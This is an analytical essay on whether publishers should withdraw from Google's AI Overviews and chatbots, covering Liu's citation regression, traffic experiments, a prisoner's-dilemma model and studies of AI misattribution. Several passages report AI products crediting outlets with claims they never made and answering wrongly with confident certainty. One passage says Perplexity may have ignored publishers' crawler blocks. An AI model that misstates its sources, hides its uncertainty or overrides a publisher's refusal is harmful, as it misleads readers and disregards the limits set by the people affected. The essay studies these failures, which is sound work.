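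Counts like these could miss a small number of departures, because Google's choice of sources changes all the time. Liu therefore ran a regression that asks, for each site on each page, whether the AI Overview cited it. The regression makes three adjustments:

- It follows the same site on the same keyword over time, so it doesn't matter if the *Gazette* has always been a favourite source on swimming pools.
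- It compares sites that appear on the same results page, which removes the effect of any change to that particular AI Overview, such as a shorter list of sources.
- It allows for changes in a site's rank.

The result is the change in the blocking sites' citation rate minus the change in the other sites' rate. It would be negative if the blockers had left in larger numbers.

The citation rate of sites that blocked Google-Extended rose by 1.10 percentage points relative to that of sites that blocked nothing, with a standard error of 0.33. On the keywords where Liu could follow a site across the change, both rates fell, but the blockers' rate fell less, from 45.0% to 44.4%, compared with a drop from 50.3% to 48.1% for the other sites.

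The positive sign probably means little, because the blockers had already been gaining slightly before 31 August. If that trend would have continued anyway, the estimate shrinks to 0.30 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.86 to 1.46. These sites started with a citation rate of about 43%, so a fall of 0.86 points is roughly what would happen if 2% of them had left completely. Even Liu's most cautious analysis therefore allows for only a small withdrawal beyond any by the other sites.

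### Amazon, Reddit and Reuters

The 1.10-point estimate limits how much any one domain can count. Without that limit, the ten largest sites make up 26% of the data and the estimate becomes −2.60 points, which appears to show a withdrawal. When Liu removed those ten sites, the estimate was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Three large sites that block Google-Extended explain the negative number. They are Amazon, Reddit and the medical archive PubMed Central. On keywords that Liu could follow throughout, Amazon's citation rate fell from 60% to 25% in the first week and had recovered only to 37% by November. Reddit's fell from 51% to 43% and then returned to 52%. But the rates for eBay and Home Depot, which didn't block Google-Extended, fell about as far as Amazon's, and a site that had opted out completely would have dropped to zero. Google probably changed how it chose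 sources in September, though Liu can't rule out that one of the three blocking sites withdrew some of its pages.

Reuters is a much better candidate. In September, AI Overviews cited it on half of the pages where it ranked. Between 2 and 19 November, they cited it on none of the 108 pages where it ranked. Its ordinary listings kept their text snippets, as they should under the new setting. In June, Phil Andraos of Reuters Digital had complained that there was "not enough data" to decide quickly, according to Digiday's *Google’s AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can’t safely use*. He expected a careful evaluation, probably with some testing.

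Reuters hasn't said whether it opted out. Another site in the study fell to zero before the setting was available and later recovered, so a drop to zero can have other causes. If Reuters did opt out, it was the only site to do so among the 423 blocking sites that Liu could follow individually into November.

### Reasons for caution

Blocking an AI crawler is a weak sign that a site wants to leave AI Overviews. Nearly two thirds of the sites that blocked Google-Extended did so with one click, through Cloudflare's ready-made robots.txt. Liu therefore looked separately at 3,014 publishers and news sites that had written the block themselves, and found no clear change in this group either (an estimate of 0.24 points, with a standard error of 0.66). But even a publisher that deliberately refuses training, which sends it no readers, may be happy to have a link in an AI answer.

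Eleven weeks is also a short time for publishers to adopt a control. Liu found that, of 87 large sites that now block Google-Extended, at most a third did so within 120 days of its launch in 2023. Low use of the new setting by mid-November is therefore weak evidence about use in a year's time, although publishers had demanded this setting for longer and knew it was coming.

Publishers also had to decide without the click data that some were waiting for, because Google released it only after the period covered by Liu's data.

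Liu's method would also miss some withdrawals. A newspaper that excluded only its recipes could still appear as a source for its news, and a publisher could begin and end a short trial withdrawal between two captures of the same keyword. The regression could detect partial withdrawals if enough sites made them, but not if only a handful did.

Liu concludes that the search penalty was not what kept these sites in AI Overviews. That seems right for most of them, at least in the short run. But a site may dislike AI Overviews and still stay because it expects to do worse by leaving.

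### What AI answers do to traffic

*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports an experiment that shows what publishers would gain if AI Overviews disappeared. The researchers recruited 1,065 Americans who used Chrome on a desktop computer and asked them to install a browser extension for two weeks. For one randomly chosen group, the extension hid every AI Overview and moved the other results up. A control group saw Google as usual.

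About 42% of searches triggered an AI Overview. On those searches, people who saw it averaged 0.38 clicks on unpaid links to other sites, compared with 0.61 for people whose extension hid it. AI Overviews cut these clicks by 38%. On searches that didn't trigger one, the two groups clicked about equally often, which is good evidence that the AI Overview caused the difference. People didn't make up for the lost clicks by searching more. Liu cites a second randomised experiment, by Wang and colleagues, that found a similar loss.

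Google has argued that AI Overviews send websites better visitors, even if they send fewer. In a later article for ProMarket, Agarwal and Sen reported no difference in how long people stayed on the sites they visited or how often they left immediately. They also revised the loss to 39.8%.

The extension in this experiment removed the whole AI Overview, but the Search Console setting removes only one site from it, so the results don't show what a publisher would gain by opting out. If the *Gazette* leaves, a reader who searches for the pool closure will probably still see an AI answer, now based on the *Herald* and the council's website. The *Gazette* won't recover most of its missing clicks, and it will also lose its link in the AI Overview.

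The value of that link is uncertain. Cohen and Davies (2026), in *Opt-out remedies will not fix AI overviews*, point to industry data in which sites cited in AI Overviews had a click-through rate in the ordinary results almost three times that of uncited sites. This probably overstates the benefit of a citation, since Google may cite sites that people were more likely to click anyway.

### Leaving chatbots

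Sites should have less to lose by withdrawing from chatbots, because chatbots send them few readers. In *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026) followed American households' desktop browsing from October 2024 to July 2025. People went on to another website from 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions and 31.1% of Google searches. Nearly three quarters of the households that used ChatGPT never followed a link from it in those ten months.

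The comparison is imperfect because a ChatGPT session can contain many questions, and plenty of sessions, such as those spent drafting an email, don't need a website. The data also predate much of ChatGPT's growth in search. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT handled a fifth as many searches as Google.

A local newspaper may do even worse than these averages. Sites funded by advertising received a share of ChatGPT's referrals that was 27.5 percentage points smaller than their share of Google's. Reference works, software tools and academic sites received larger shares from ChatGPT than from Google.

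Chatbots can also reduce publishers' visits from Google. Shi and colleagues found that households made more ordinary searches in the first few weeks after they started using ChatGPT, but after five to seven months they made about 39% fewer than before they started. The households chose when to start, so ChatGPT may not have caused the whole drop. A site can't recover those searches by blocking ChatGPT.

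Blocking AI crawlers might even reduce a publisher's traffic. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, studied 30 large American newspaper sites, most of which began blocking AI crawlers from mid-2023. They compared traffic at sites that had blocked the crawlers with traffic at sites that hadn't yet blocked them or never did. Sites lost about 7% of their visits in the six weeks after blocking.

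Some of the lost visits might have come from bots, so Zhao and Berman also checked a panel of real people's browsing and found a drop of similar size. But the panel is small, and its margin of error runs from a 15% loss to a 2% gain. The effect was no longer statistically significant after about 20 weeks, and they found no effect among smaller news sites. An earlier draft put the loss much higher, at 23% according to PPC Land.

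AI products sent news sites very few readers in 2023, so Zhao and Berman suggest that people visited a newspaper less because chatbots stopped mentioning it. But the sites mostly blocked OpenAI's crawlers first, and blocking a training crawler can't remove anything from a finished model, so it is hard to see how this would reduce a newspaper's visits by 7% within six weeks. Their main analysis also stops in May 2024, when Google launched AI Overviews, so it doesn't show what a site would lose by opting out of them.

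Yu-Kai Lin, whom Liu cites, found that news sites fell in traffic rankings when they blocked OpenAI's search crawler but not when they blocked its training crawler. This makes more sense, because only the search crawler affects whether ChatGPT's answers link to a site. But a fall in rank doesn't show how many visits a site lost.

### Why each site stays when all would gain by leaving

Suppose that the *Gazette* and several similar papers all cover the same town. The number of visits that the *Gazette* gets from searches about local news depends on what it does and what the others do:

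| | The other papers stay | The other papers leave |
|---|---|---|
| The *Gazette* stays | 70 | 110 |
| The *Gazette* leaves | 60 | 100 |

If all the papers stay, AI Overviews answer many readers' questions and the *Gazette* gets 70 visits. If only the *Gazette* leaves, Google writes the same answers from the other papers' articles and the *Gazette* drops to 60. If they all leave, Google can no longer answer most of these questions, so more readers click and the *Gazette* gets 100. If every paper except the *Gazette* leaves, the *Gazette* gets every link in the AI answers and reaches 110.

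The editor doesn't know what the other papers will do, but the *Gazette* gets more visits by staying either way. It gets 70 instead of 60 if they stay, and 110 instead of 100 if they leave. Every other editor can make the same calculation, so all the papers stay and get 70 visits each, although they would have had 100 each if all had left.

Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Publishers can all freely choose to stay and all be worse off for it, so Liu's results don't show whether publishers are content. A promise to leave together wouldn't be enough, because each paper would gain 10 visits by breaking it. The papers would need a binding agreement, which may raise antitrust problems because they are competitors.

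The numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends on which are larger. Agarwal and Sen's experiment suggests that publishers as a group would get many more clicks without AI Overviews. But nobody has shown that a joint withdrawal would make the Overviews disappear. Google could answer the pool question from the council's press release, a residents' forum or a paper outside the agreement. If the *Gazette* would get only 65 visits after all the papers in the agreement withdrew, they would be right to stay.

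The dilemma also disappears for a publisher that Google can't replace. If the *Gazette* was the only paper at the council meeting and nobody has rewritten its story, it should withdraw even if no other publisher does, because withdrawing might bring it 80 visits.

Publishers face a similar problem in finding out what an opt-out would do. The first big newspaper to try it risks its own traffic, while its competitors can learn from the result without taking that risk, so a publisher could want someone to opt out and still hope that another goes first. Digiday points out that publishers that depend on advertising are least able to take the risk. Tobitt reports that at a Press Gazette conference in June, senior publishers heard that it would be a "travesty" if none of them used the opt-out.

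### Can an unused right improve a deal?

Low use of the setting that lets publishers leave AI Overviews doesn't prove that it has failed. Publishers might get paid to stay because they can leave, just as workers who are free to strike may get a pay rise without striking. Liu accepts this possibility.

With these invented numbers, the *Gazette* could have lost most of its 70 visits by leaving before the setting existed, so Google had no reason to take a threat to leave seriously. Now the paper would lose 10 visits. That is a big improvement, but the *Gazette* would still be threatening to harm itself, and Google would hardly notice if it left.

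If all the papers negotiated together, their threat to withdraw would be much stronger. Each would gain 30 visits from a joint withdrawal, so Google would have to offer each paper at least the value of those visits to stay. If Google paid, AI Overviews would keep citing all the papers, and a study like Liu's would detect no change.

Cohen and Davies think the opt-out gives publishers very little, mainly because it addresses the wrong harm. AI Overviews keep readers on Google whichever articles they draw on, so a publisher can't win those readers back by removing its own articles. They also argue that adding another bad option doesn't make anyone freer. Staying earns a site no licence fee, and they call opting out "an act of commercial self-sabotage" because it gives the site's rivals an advantage.

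They made this argument before the setting became available to everyone, and Liu's results fit their prediction that publishers wouldn't use it. The argument is convincing for most websites, which act alone and are easy to replace, but less convincing for Reuters or for publishers that negotiate as a group.

The two researchers also submitted their objection to the CMA, which cites it in its final decision. The CMA replied that it still thought its order would help correct the imbalance in bargaining power. It promised to monitor whether publishers could secure fair payment and, if needed, to bring forward "further measures to ensure a fair exchange of value".

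The CMA gives no reason why a publisher would carry out its threat to withdraw while its rivals stay. Elsewhere in the decision, it argues more convincingly that controls over individual pages and directories would let more publishers withdraw some of their content, which would give Google a stronger incentive to make staying worthwhile.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the right to opt out is worth something. Google has reportedly threatened to deny pilot deals to publishers that opt out, which it would have little reason to do if it didn't care whether they left. But it announced the first of these deals months before the opt-out setting existed, so the opt-out can't have been the only reason for them. Sajeeda Merali, who heads Britain's Professional Publishers Association, called the opt-out an essential safeguard, but said that without a clear model for licensing "the commercial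 imbalance remains" (Digiday's *Google’s forced AI opt out*).

Cohen and Davies would prefer regulators to deal with AI Overviews themselves. In Wolters Kluwer's *AI Overviews Are Harming Competition, Letting Publishers Opt-out Won’t Help*, Davies suggests either a licence fee or an interim order restricting AI Overviews. He acknowledges that a fee could make publishers financially dependent on Google and wouldn't bring them readers. An interim order would address the lost traffic directly, but it would take AI Overviews away from people who like them.

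Page-level control, due by March 2027, may better test whether the opt-out works as a bargaining tool. The *Gazette* could then withdraw only its exclusives. Google has no substitute for those, and the threat to withdraw them is the most believable.

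## Do source-side controls reduce misattribution?

A publisher may also want to keep its work out of AI answers to protect its reputation. An answer that links to the *Gazette* but invents a quotation from the council leader harms the paper even if it sends a few readers. Blocks, licences and attribution rules could reduce such errors, but there is little direct evidence that any of them does. Withdrawal might even make them more common, because an AI product that can't access the *Gazette*'s article may still name the paper while relying on somebody else's version of the story.

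### How often AI products get sources wrong

Apple's false headlines under the BBC's name and lawsuits over invented articles show that misattribution happens, but not how often. Google could measure how often it happens, but the CMA dropped its plan to make the company publish factuality figures, so outsiders have to test AI products themselves by asking them questions.

The best-known study is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 such broadcasters in 18 countries judged how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered news questions in 14 languages, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. Sourcing problems were the most common (31%), ahead of inaccuracy (20%) and missing context (14%), according to Press Gazette. When asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi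 salute, Gemini named a satirical segment on Radio France as its source but linked to a *Telegraph* video on YouTube.

The 31% covers several kinds of failure, including answers with no source and claims that the cited page doesn't support, so the share of answers that credited an outlet with something it never said must be lower. Gemini also raised the average, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than double the rate of any other assistant, according to the EBU (2025). The EBU was still citing its 45% figure in July 2026, in Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

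Columbia University researchers ran a narrower test in February 2025 for the Tow Center's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. They pasted excerpts from 200 articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, into eight AI search tools and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Perplexity got 37% wrong and Grok 3 got 94% wrong. DeepSeek named the wrong source for 115 of the 200 excerpts.

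These scores are poor, because an ordinary Google search would have found each article in its first three results. The test shows that the tools were bad at identifying a passage's publisher. But few readers ask an assistant where a paragraph came from, and the error rate doesn't apply to questions such as "is the pool closing?"

Chatbots have done better on factual accuracy in more recent tests. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions in six languages about the same day's BBC stories, over two weeks in February 2026. The chatbots answered 88% correctly, and the best four exceeded 90%. On one later day, the researchers asked questions both with and without answer options. Accuracy fell from 87% with the options to about 70% without them, which is probably closer to what readers get.

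A chatbot in this test could score a point using any source, so the results don't measure whether it credited the right one. But the researchers also classified the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 71.5% of them, the chatbot had found nothing useful or had found a different source with different details. Only 49 of all 12,600 answers were wrong because the chatbot had found the right source but misread it. The questions were multiple-choice, though, so the chatbots had no opportunity to invent quotations.

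Readers cause some of the errors. When Suzgun and colleagues slipped a false detail into their questions, the accuracy of four leading chatbots fell from 88–96% to 19–70%. In one question, they asked how much of the Project 2025 policy programme the White House had started or completed "according to the Heritage Foundation", although the BBC had credited the figure to the Center for Progressive Reform. A chatbot that simply supplies the number confirms the user's false attribution, and a publisher can do little to prevent that.

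A different weakness of Google's AI Overviews is that the passages they link to often don't support their claims. Webb (2026), in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, describes a test by Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models. In early 2026, 91% of 1,609 AI Overviews answered a factual question correctly, but the linked passages supported only 67% of their claims. Just 39% of the Overviews were both correct and fully supported.

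A claim beside a link that doesn't support it is a form of misattribution, so a third of claims is an alarming share. That figure may overstate the rate for news. The questions tested general knowledge, and Oumi checked each claim only against the passage Google had linked to, so the rest of the page might have supported it. AI models did most of the judging, with a small check by hand. Google objected that the questions were unrepresentative and that some of the official answers were wrong.

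Missing credit is much more common than false credit. In *AI News Audit* (2026), Bridgman and Owen of McGill University gave four AI models web search and asked them about 140 recent stories from seven Canadian outlets. When the question didn't mention an outlet or ask for sources, 52% of answers linked to a Canadian news site, but only 1% to 16%, depending on the model, named the outlet that published the story. They used the companies' cheaper models, though a small pilot with the more expensive ones found no significant difference.

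These studies measure different things, so there is no single figure for how often AI products misattribute news. In early 2026, AI products usually got simple facts right, rarely named the newsroom, and often linked to passages that didn't support everything they wrote. AI companies have since released newer models, which may do better.

### Does blocking keep an outlet out of the answers?

The BBC's attempts to keep AI companies away from its work have largely succeeded in ChatGPT. In January 2026, *Revealed*, from the British think tank IPPR, found that ChatGPT didn't use the BBC as a source for news. Suzgun and colleagues similarly found that GPT-5 cited the BBC in 0.2% of its answers, even though every question came from a BBC story. OpenAI said that it respects the choice of publishers such as the BBC, according to City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*.

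Other products behaved differently. In the same IPPR research, Perplexity drew on the BBC in 36% of its answers, although the BBC blocks its crawlers (Tobitt, 2026, *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands*). Suzgun and colleagues found that Grok cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers. Google's AI Overviews used the BBC for 52.5% of IPPR's news queries, but at that time the BBC couldn't opt out without damaging its ordinary search listings.

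The Tow Center's results suggest how a blocked outlet can still appear in chatbot answers. *USA Today* blocked ChatGPT's crawler, but ChatGPT cited a copy of a *USA Today* article on Yahoo News. Perplexity Pro correctly identified nearly a third of 90 excerpts from articles that it shouldn't have been able to read. The free version identified all ten excerpts from *National Geographic*, which blocked Perplexity's crawlers and kept the articles behind a paywall. Perplexity may have ignored the block or found the passages quoted elsewhere.

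Paywalls gave the Canadian outlets little protection either. The AI models Bridgman and Owen tested covered at least some of the distinctive reporting in 64% of answers about paywalled stories and 70% of answers about free ones. A paywall worked only when an outlet had reported something nobody else had. The models usually seemed to find the same news on a free site, though in some cases they linked to a paywalled page and copied long passages from it.

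This is direct evidence about whether blocked work appears in answers, but it doesn't show whether the remaining mentions are more or less accurate than before, which a publisher worried about its reputation needs to know.

The Tow Center's test comes closest to answering this question, because it included publishers that blocked crawlers and publishers that didn't. Access didn't guarantee correct credit. None of the publishers blocked Copilot, yet it declined more questions than it answered. Ten publishers allowed Google to use their work in Gemini, which gave only one completely correct answer in the whole test. ChatGPT never declined to answer, although some publishers had blocked it. It identified 134 of 200 articles incorrectly and expressed doubt only 15 times.

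Blocking an assistant that guesses like this could lead it to credit the wrong publisher. If ChatGPT can't read the *Gazette*'s article, it may attribute a paragraph from it to the *Herald* because the paragraph sounds like the *Herald*'s writing. This is an inference from how ChatGPT behaved in early 2025. The researchers didn't test it on the same articles before and after a publisher blocked it.

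### Are paying partners cited more accurately?

The Tow Center found no consistent advantage for publishers with licences. *Time* had deals with OpenAI and Perplexity, and was among the publishers whose articles the tools identified most accurately. Hearst, which owns the *San Francisco Chronicle*, had a deal with OpenAI, but ChatGPT correctly identified only one of ten *Chronicle* excerpts and gave no link for it. The *Texas Tribune* partnered with Perplexity, but Perplexity Pro cited syndicated copies of three of its ten articles.

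The test used ten excerpts per publisher with one attempt at each, so it can't show whether *Time* did well because of its deals. It does show that a deal didn't guarantee accurate credit then. Mark Howard, *Time*'s chief operating officer, told the researchers that the AI companies intended to present the magazine's work accurately but had not promised to be right 100% of the time.

Newer data suggest that licences may affect how often a publisher appears. *ChatGPT's top news sources revealed* reports that, in IPPR's research, the *Guardian*, which has a deal with OpenAI, featured in 58% of ChatGPT's answers and the *Telegraph* in 4%. Some of that difference may reflect what the two papers publish or how much of it is free to read. IPPR didn't check whether ChatGPT reported the *Guardian*'s articles correctly.

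A source that is cited more often can also suffer more errors in total, even if its error rate is lower. Suppose that, in every thousand answers, an assistant cites a partner in 580 and misreports it in 2% of those, and cites an outsider in 40 and misreports it in 10% of those. The partner suffers about 12 errors, compared with 4 for the outsider.

There is still good reason to expect licences to help. Chatbots in Suzgun and colleagues' test went wrong mostly because they failed to find the right article, and a licence can give an AI company a complete, current feed with the correct address for every story. But the assistant also has to use the licensed copy instead of the one on Yahoo News. A publisher negotiating a deal should probably ask for that preference in writing, since Perplexity's treatment of the *Texas Tribune* shows that a licence doesn't guarantee it.

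### Do more links make an answer more faithful?

Britain's attribution duty for Google took effect only on 3 December 2026, so it is too early to compare answers before and after it. Other evidence suggests that such a duty could reduce missing credit a lot, but false claims much less.

AI models can name their sources when users ask them to. In Bridgman and Owen's test, the share of answers naming the outlet rose to between 74% (Grok) and 97% (Claude) when the question included its name and a request for citations. Including the name made the task much easier, but the companies could presumably instruct their models to name sources more often by default.

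Suzgun and colleagues found only a weak and statistically insignificant correlation between how often six chatbots included links in their answers and how accurate those answers were. GPT-5 included a link in 97.8% of its answers, the second-highest rate, but ranked fifth for accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro included links least often and ranked third. Six chatbots are too few to rule out a real relationship, and they differ in many ways besides how often they link.

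Oumi tested 158 questions on Google's AI Overviews in late 2025, when they ran on Gemini 2, and again in early 2026, when they ran on Gemini 3. The share of correct answers rose from 89% to 94%. But the share that were both correct and fully supported by their links fell from 52% to 38%, which made the answers harder to check.

Writing a claim and choosing a link are partly separate steps, so Google could add more links to an AI Overview without changing its text. If the text already contained an invented quotation from the council leader, a larger link to the *Gazette* would only make the false attribution more convincing.

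Naming sources more often also creates more opportunities to misreport them. Suppose 1,000 answers use the *Gazette*'s reporting, 100 of them name the paper, and 10 of those misstate what it reported. If a new rule makes the assistant name the paper in 900 answers and the error rate stays at 10%, false statements under the paper's name rise from 10 to 90, while uncredited answers fall from 900 to 100.

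Many publishers would accept that trade, because readers would at least know whose work they were reading and could check it. But it means that a regulator has to judge an attribution rule by comparing each credited claim in a sample of answers with the article, not by counting links.

### What replaces a missing article?

If the *Gazette* blocks an assistant, the assistant can usually still answer from other pages. This can hurt the *Gazette* when those pages mention it by name.

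Suppose the *Gazette* reports that a pool will close in March but that a survey could save it. The *Herald* rewrites the story, citing the *Gazette* for the closure but leaving out the survey. An assistant that reads only the *Herald* may repeat its account faithfully and still misrepresent the *Gazette* by telling people it reported a definite closure. The *Gazette* can't fix this by clarifying its own article, because the assistant never reads it.

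Such replacements cause many errors even without a block. In 32.7% of the wrong answers in Suzgun and colleagues' study, the chatbot had found a source on the right topic with different details. In one case, a BBC Hindi article reported that Indians made up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but chatbots found English sources that said 10% to 12% and used that figure instead. The researchers call such answers "smart wrong" because they match the page the chatbot read.

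Local news is especially vulnerable. Chatbots most often failed to find anything useful when a question concerned a local detail or a person few outlets had covered, and most of what the *Gazette* publishes is about such details and people.

The replacement may also come from a less careful publisher, because reputable news sites are far more likely to block AI crawlers. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) reports that, among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of reputable news sites blocked at least one AI crawler completely, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. The reputable sites' files mentioned an average of 15.5 AI crawlers, compared with 0.77 for the misinformation sites. Liu cites a study by Kai Zhu that found that outlets with a record of factual reporting block AI crawlers several times as often as outlets with a poor record.

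*When Search Eats the Web* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which AI answers take traffic away from publishers, the best publishers leave first because they have alternatives, and the remaining pages get worse. This is plausible, but a model can't show that it is happening.

The supply of pages for AI answers has also shrunk less than blocking figures suggest. A newspaper counts as a blocker if it blocks just one AI crawler, even one that only collects training data. A misinformation site that allows every crawler still has to rank well enough for an AI product to use it.

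Refusals clearly change which outlets AI products cite, as the BBC's absence from ChatGPT shows. It is much less clear that they make the answers worse. Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited the BBC in Suzgun and colleagues' test but answered 90.4% of the questions about BBC stories correctly. GPT-5, which almost never cited the BBC, answered 85.0% correctly, and Grok 4, which cited it most, answered 95.0% correctly. Losing the BBC might explain part of that gap, but so might any other difference between the three models. Many outlets also cover the same events as the BBC, so its stories are easier to replace than the *Gazette*'s.

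Another test casts some doubt on the idea that refusals are filling AI answers with propaganda. NPR, the American public radio network, and NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots mostly rejected the false claims and did better than both the search engines and the AI summaries above search results (Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*).

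If publishers' refusals were the main problem, the chatbots would more likely have done worse than Google's AI Overviews, because many reputable publishers had blocked the chatbot companies' crawlers by then, while nearly all remained in AI Overviews. But the chatbots may have been better at recognising propaganda, which could hide some of the damage from losing good sources.

Some AI answers cite unreliable sources. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) gives one example, but it doesn't show that chatbots cited the outlet because other publishers had refused access. Facebook and Reddit were the second and fourth most common sources in Oumi's test of AI Overviews, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. Google chose those sites while almost every newspaper was still available to it, so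 its ranking can matter more than which publishers have withdrawn.

### When does withdrawal backfire?

A numerical example shows when withdrawal would reduce false statements about a publisher. Suppose people ask an AI product 1,000 questions on subjects the *Gazette* covers, and it cites the *Gazette* directly in 44% of its answers. The 44% is how often AI Overviews cited a site that ranked in the top ten in Liu's data, and the other numbers are invented.

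The product misstates the article in 10% of the answers that cite it directly. In 5% of the remaining answers, it names the *Gazette* because another page mentioned the paper. It gets 30% of these second-hand mentions wrong, since a rewrite may already have introduced a mistake.

After the *Gazette* withdraws, the direct citations disappear. But the product now has to answer those 440 questions from other pages, and some of those pages credit the *Gazette*. Second-hand mentions therefore rise, perhaps to 15% or 20% of all answers:

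| | Answers that name the *Gazette* | Share that are wrong | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, cited directly | 440 | 10% | 44 |
| Before, named second-hand | 28 | 30% | 8 |
| **Before, total** | **468** | **11%** | **52** |
| After, if 15% name it second-hand | 150 | 30% | 45 |
| After, if 20% name it second-hand | 200 | 30% | 60 |

Withdrawal prevents about seven errors if the second-hand rate is 15% and adds about eight if it is 20%. The general condition is that withdrawal reduces errors only if

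```
s₂ × f  <  (d × e) + (1 − d) × s₁ × f
```

Before the source withdraws, *d* is the share of answers that cite it directly, *e* is the share of those answers that are wrong, and *s₁* is the share of the other answers that name it second-hand. After withdrawal, *s₂* is the share of all answers that name it second-hand. *f* is the error rate for second-hand mentions, assumed to be the same before and after withdrawal. With the numbers above, the break-even value of *s₂* is about 17.5%.

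The result depends heavily on how often the product misreports an article it has read. If the direct error rate is 1% instead of 10%, the *Gazette* starts with only about 13 errors and the break-even value drops to 4.3%, so withdrawal would backfire even if second-hand mentions stayed at 5%. If the direct error rate is 20%, withdrawal helps as long as second-hand mentions stay below 32%.

The existing studies don't settle which rate is realistic. The chatbots in Suzgun and colleagues' test rarely misread the right article, which suggests a low rate. The unsupported claims Oumi found suggest a higher one, as does *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers* (2026), in which three browsers' summaries of CBS News articles averaged 71.4% to 88.5% accuracy. A browser's summary of an open article contains many more claims than a multiple-choice answer, so there are more chances for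 error.

Even when withdrawal reduces the number of errors, it can give readers more reason to distrust each mention of the publisher in an AI answer. In the *Gazette* example with a second-hand rate of 15%, errors fall from 52 to 45, but the share of mentions that are wrong rises from 11% to 30%.

The table also leaves out missing credit. Suppose that after the *Gazette* withdraws, 100 answers use its reporting through the *Herald*'s rewrite without naming the *Gazette*. Withdrawal would then add 100 cases of misattribution while preventing seven false statements. It therefore makes more sense for a publisher that mainly fears invented quotations than for one that mainly wants recognition.

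The example also assumes that the AI product obeys the refusal. Google's setting seems to remove a site's citations, but Perplexity continued to use the BBC's content. If a product keeps citing a site directly, the errors in those citations will continue.

### An experiment that would measure the effect

Page-level control over Google's AI answers, due by 3 March 2027, would make a randomized experiment possible. Each participating publisher would choose pairs of similar stories, such as reports on two council votes of about the same prominence. A coin toss would decide which story in each pair to withdraw from the AI answers and which to leave in.

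Once the setting had taken effect, researchers would search for both stories from within the UK, where the order applies. They would repeat each search several times because AI answers vary. Fact-checkers who didn't know which stories the publishers had withdrawn would compare each answer with the original article and record:

- whether it names or links to the publisher, and whether it relies on the publisher's own page or somebody else's
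- whether the publisher really reported what the answer credits to it
- whether the answer uses the publisher's exclusive details without credit.

The main result should be the number of errors per 1,000 answers, including answers that never mention the publisher. Counting only the answers that mention it would miss the main benefit of withdrawal, which is that the publisher's name comes up less often.

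The experiment should include both exclusives and widely covered stories, because an exclusive has fewer substitutes. In some towns, all the papers could withdraw their versions of the same story, if their competition lawyers agreed. Comparing those towns with towns where only one paper withdrew would help show whether collective refusal leaves Google with worse sources.

*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher et al., 2026) offers a way to measure that. Experts in journalism and policy wrote standards for classifying the sources an AI answer cites, for example as primary, journalistic or informal, and for flagging outlets under state control. The researchers had an AI judge apply these standards and compared its decisions with the experts' own. The decisions matched fairly well on the type of source and very well on state control. But NewsBench's factuality test checks whether a claim is true, so it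 could pass a true statement that the *Gazette* never made. People would still have to compare the answers with the articles to catch such errors.

The experiment would also have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from 52 errors per 1,000 answers to 45 or 60, researchers would need about 14,000 answers in each group. They could collect 20 answers on each of 700 withdrawn stories and 20 on each of 700 that stayed. In practice they would need more stories, because answers about the same story tend to repeat the same mistake.

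## How far should a source's wishes bind a reader's own tools?

Many people who think the *Gazette* should be able to keep its pool story out of Google's AI answers would object if it could also stop a subscriber from pressing "summarise" in her own browser. The article is the same in both cases, and the model may be too. The difference lies in who asked for the summary, who picked the article and whose machine requested the page:

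| What happens | Did the reader ask for AI? | Who picked the article? | Who requests it from the *Gazette*? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google shows an AI Overview above its results | No | Google | Google, in advance |
| An assistant answers "is the pool closing?" from several pages | Yes | The assistant | The AI company or its search supplier |
| An assistant summarises an article whose address the reader pasted | Yes | The reader | The AI company, on request |
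| The browser summarises an article that the reader has open | Yes | The reader | The reader's browser |

Google chooses to show an AI Overview. If the *Gazette* withdraws its article from the overview, the reader loses nothing she asked for, so the paper's refusal should carry the most weight here.

Someone who asks an assistant the question wants an AI answer, but she hasn't asked it to use the *Gazette*. The assistant can respect the paper's refusal and use the council's website instead. She may get a worse answer, and if every local source refused she might get none, but a single refusal rarely harms her much, so it should normally bind the assistant too.

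The case is harder when a reader pastes an article's address into an AI tool, because she has chosen the article and could open it herself. But the AI company's servers fetch the page, so no person visits the *Gazette*'s site or sees its advertisements.

Once the article is open on the reader's screen, the *Gazette* has delivered it and had its chance to charge for it. She could read only the last paragraph, or ask her son what the article says, and it is hard to see why the *Gazette* should have more say if she uses software instead.

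Who decided to make the summary matters more than where the software runs. Apple's notification summaries use text already on the phone, but nobody who read the false summary "Luigi Mangione shoots himself" had asked for a summary of that BBC alert. Kindle's "Ask This Book" is closer to the browser button, because the reader has the book and types the question. The BBC therefore had a better case against Apple than authors have against Amazon.

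### Do readers benefit from summaries they didn't ask for?

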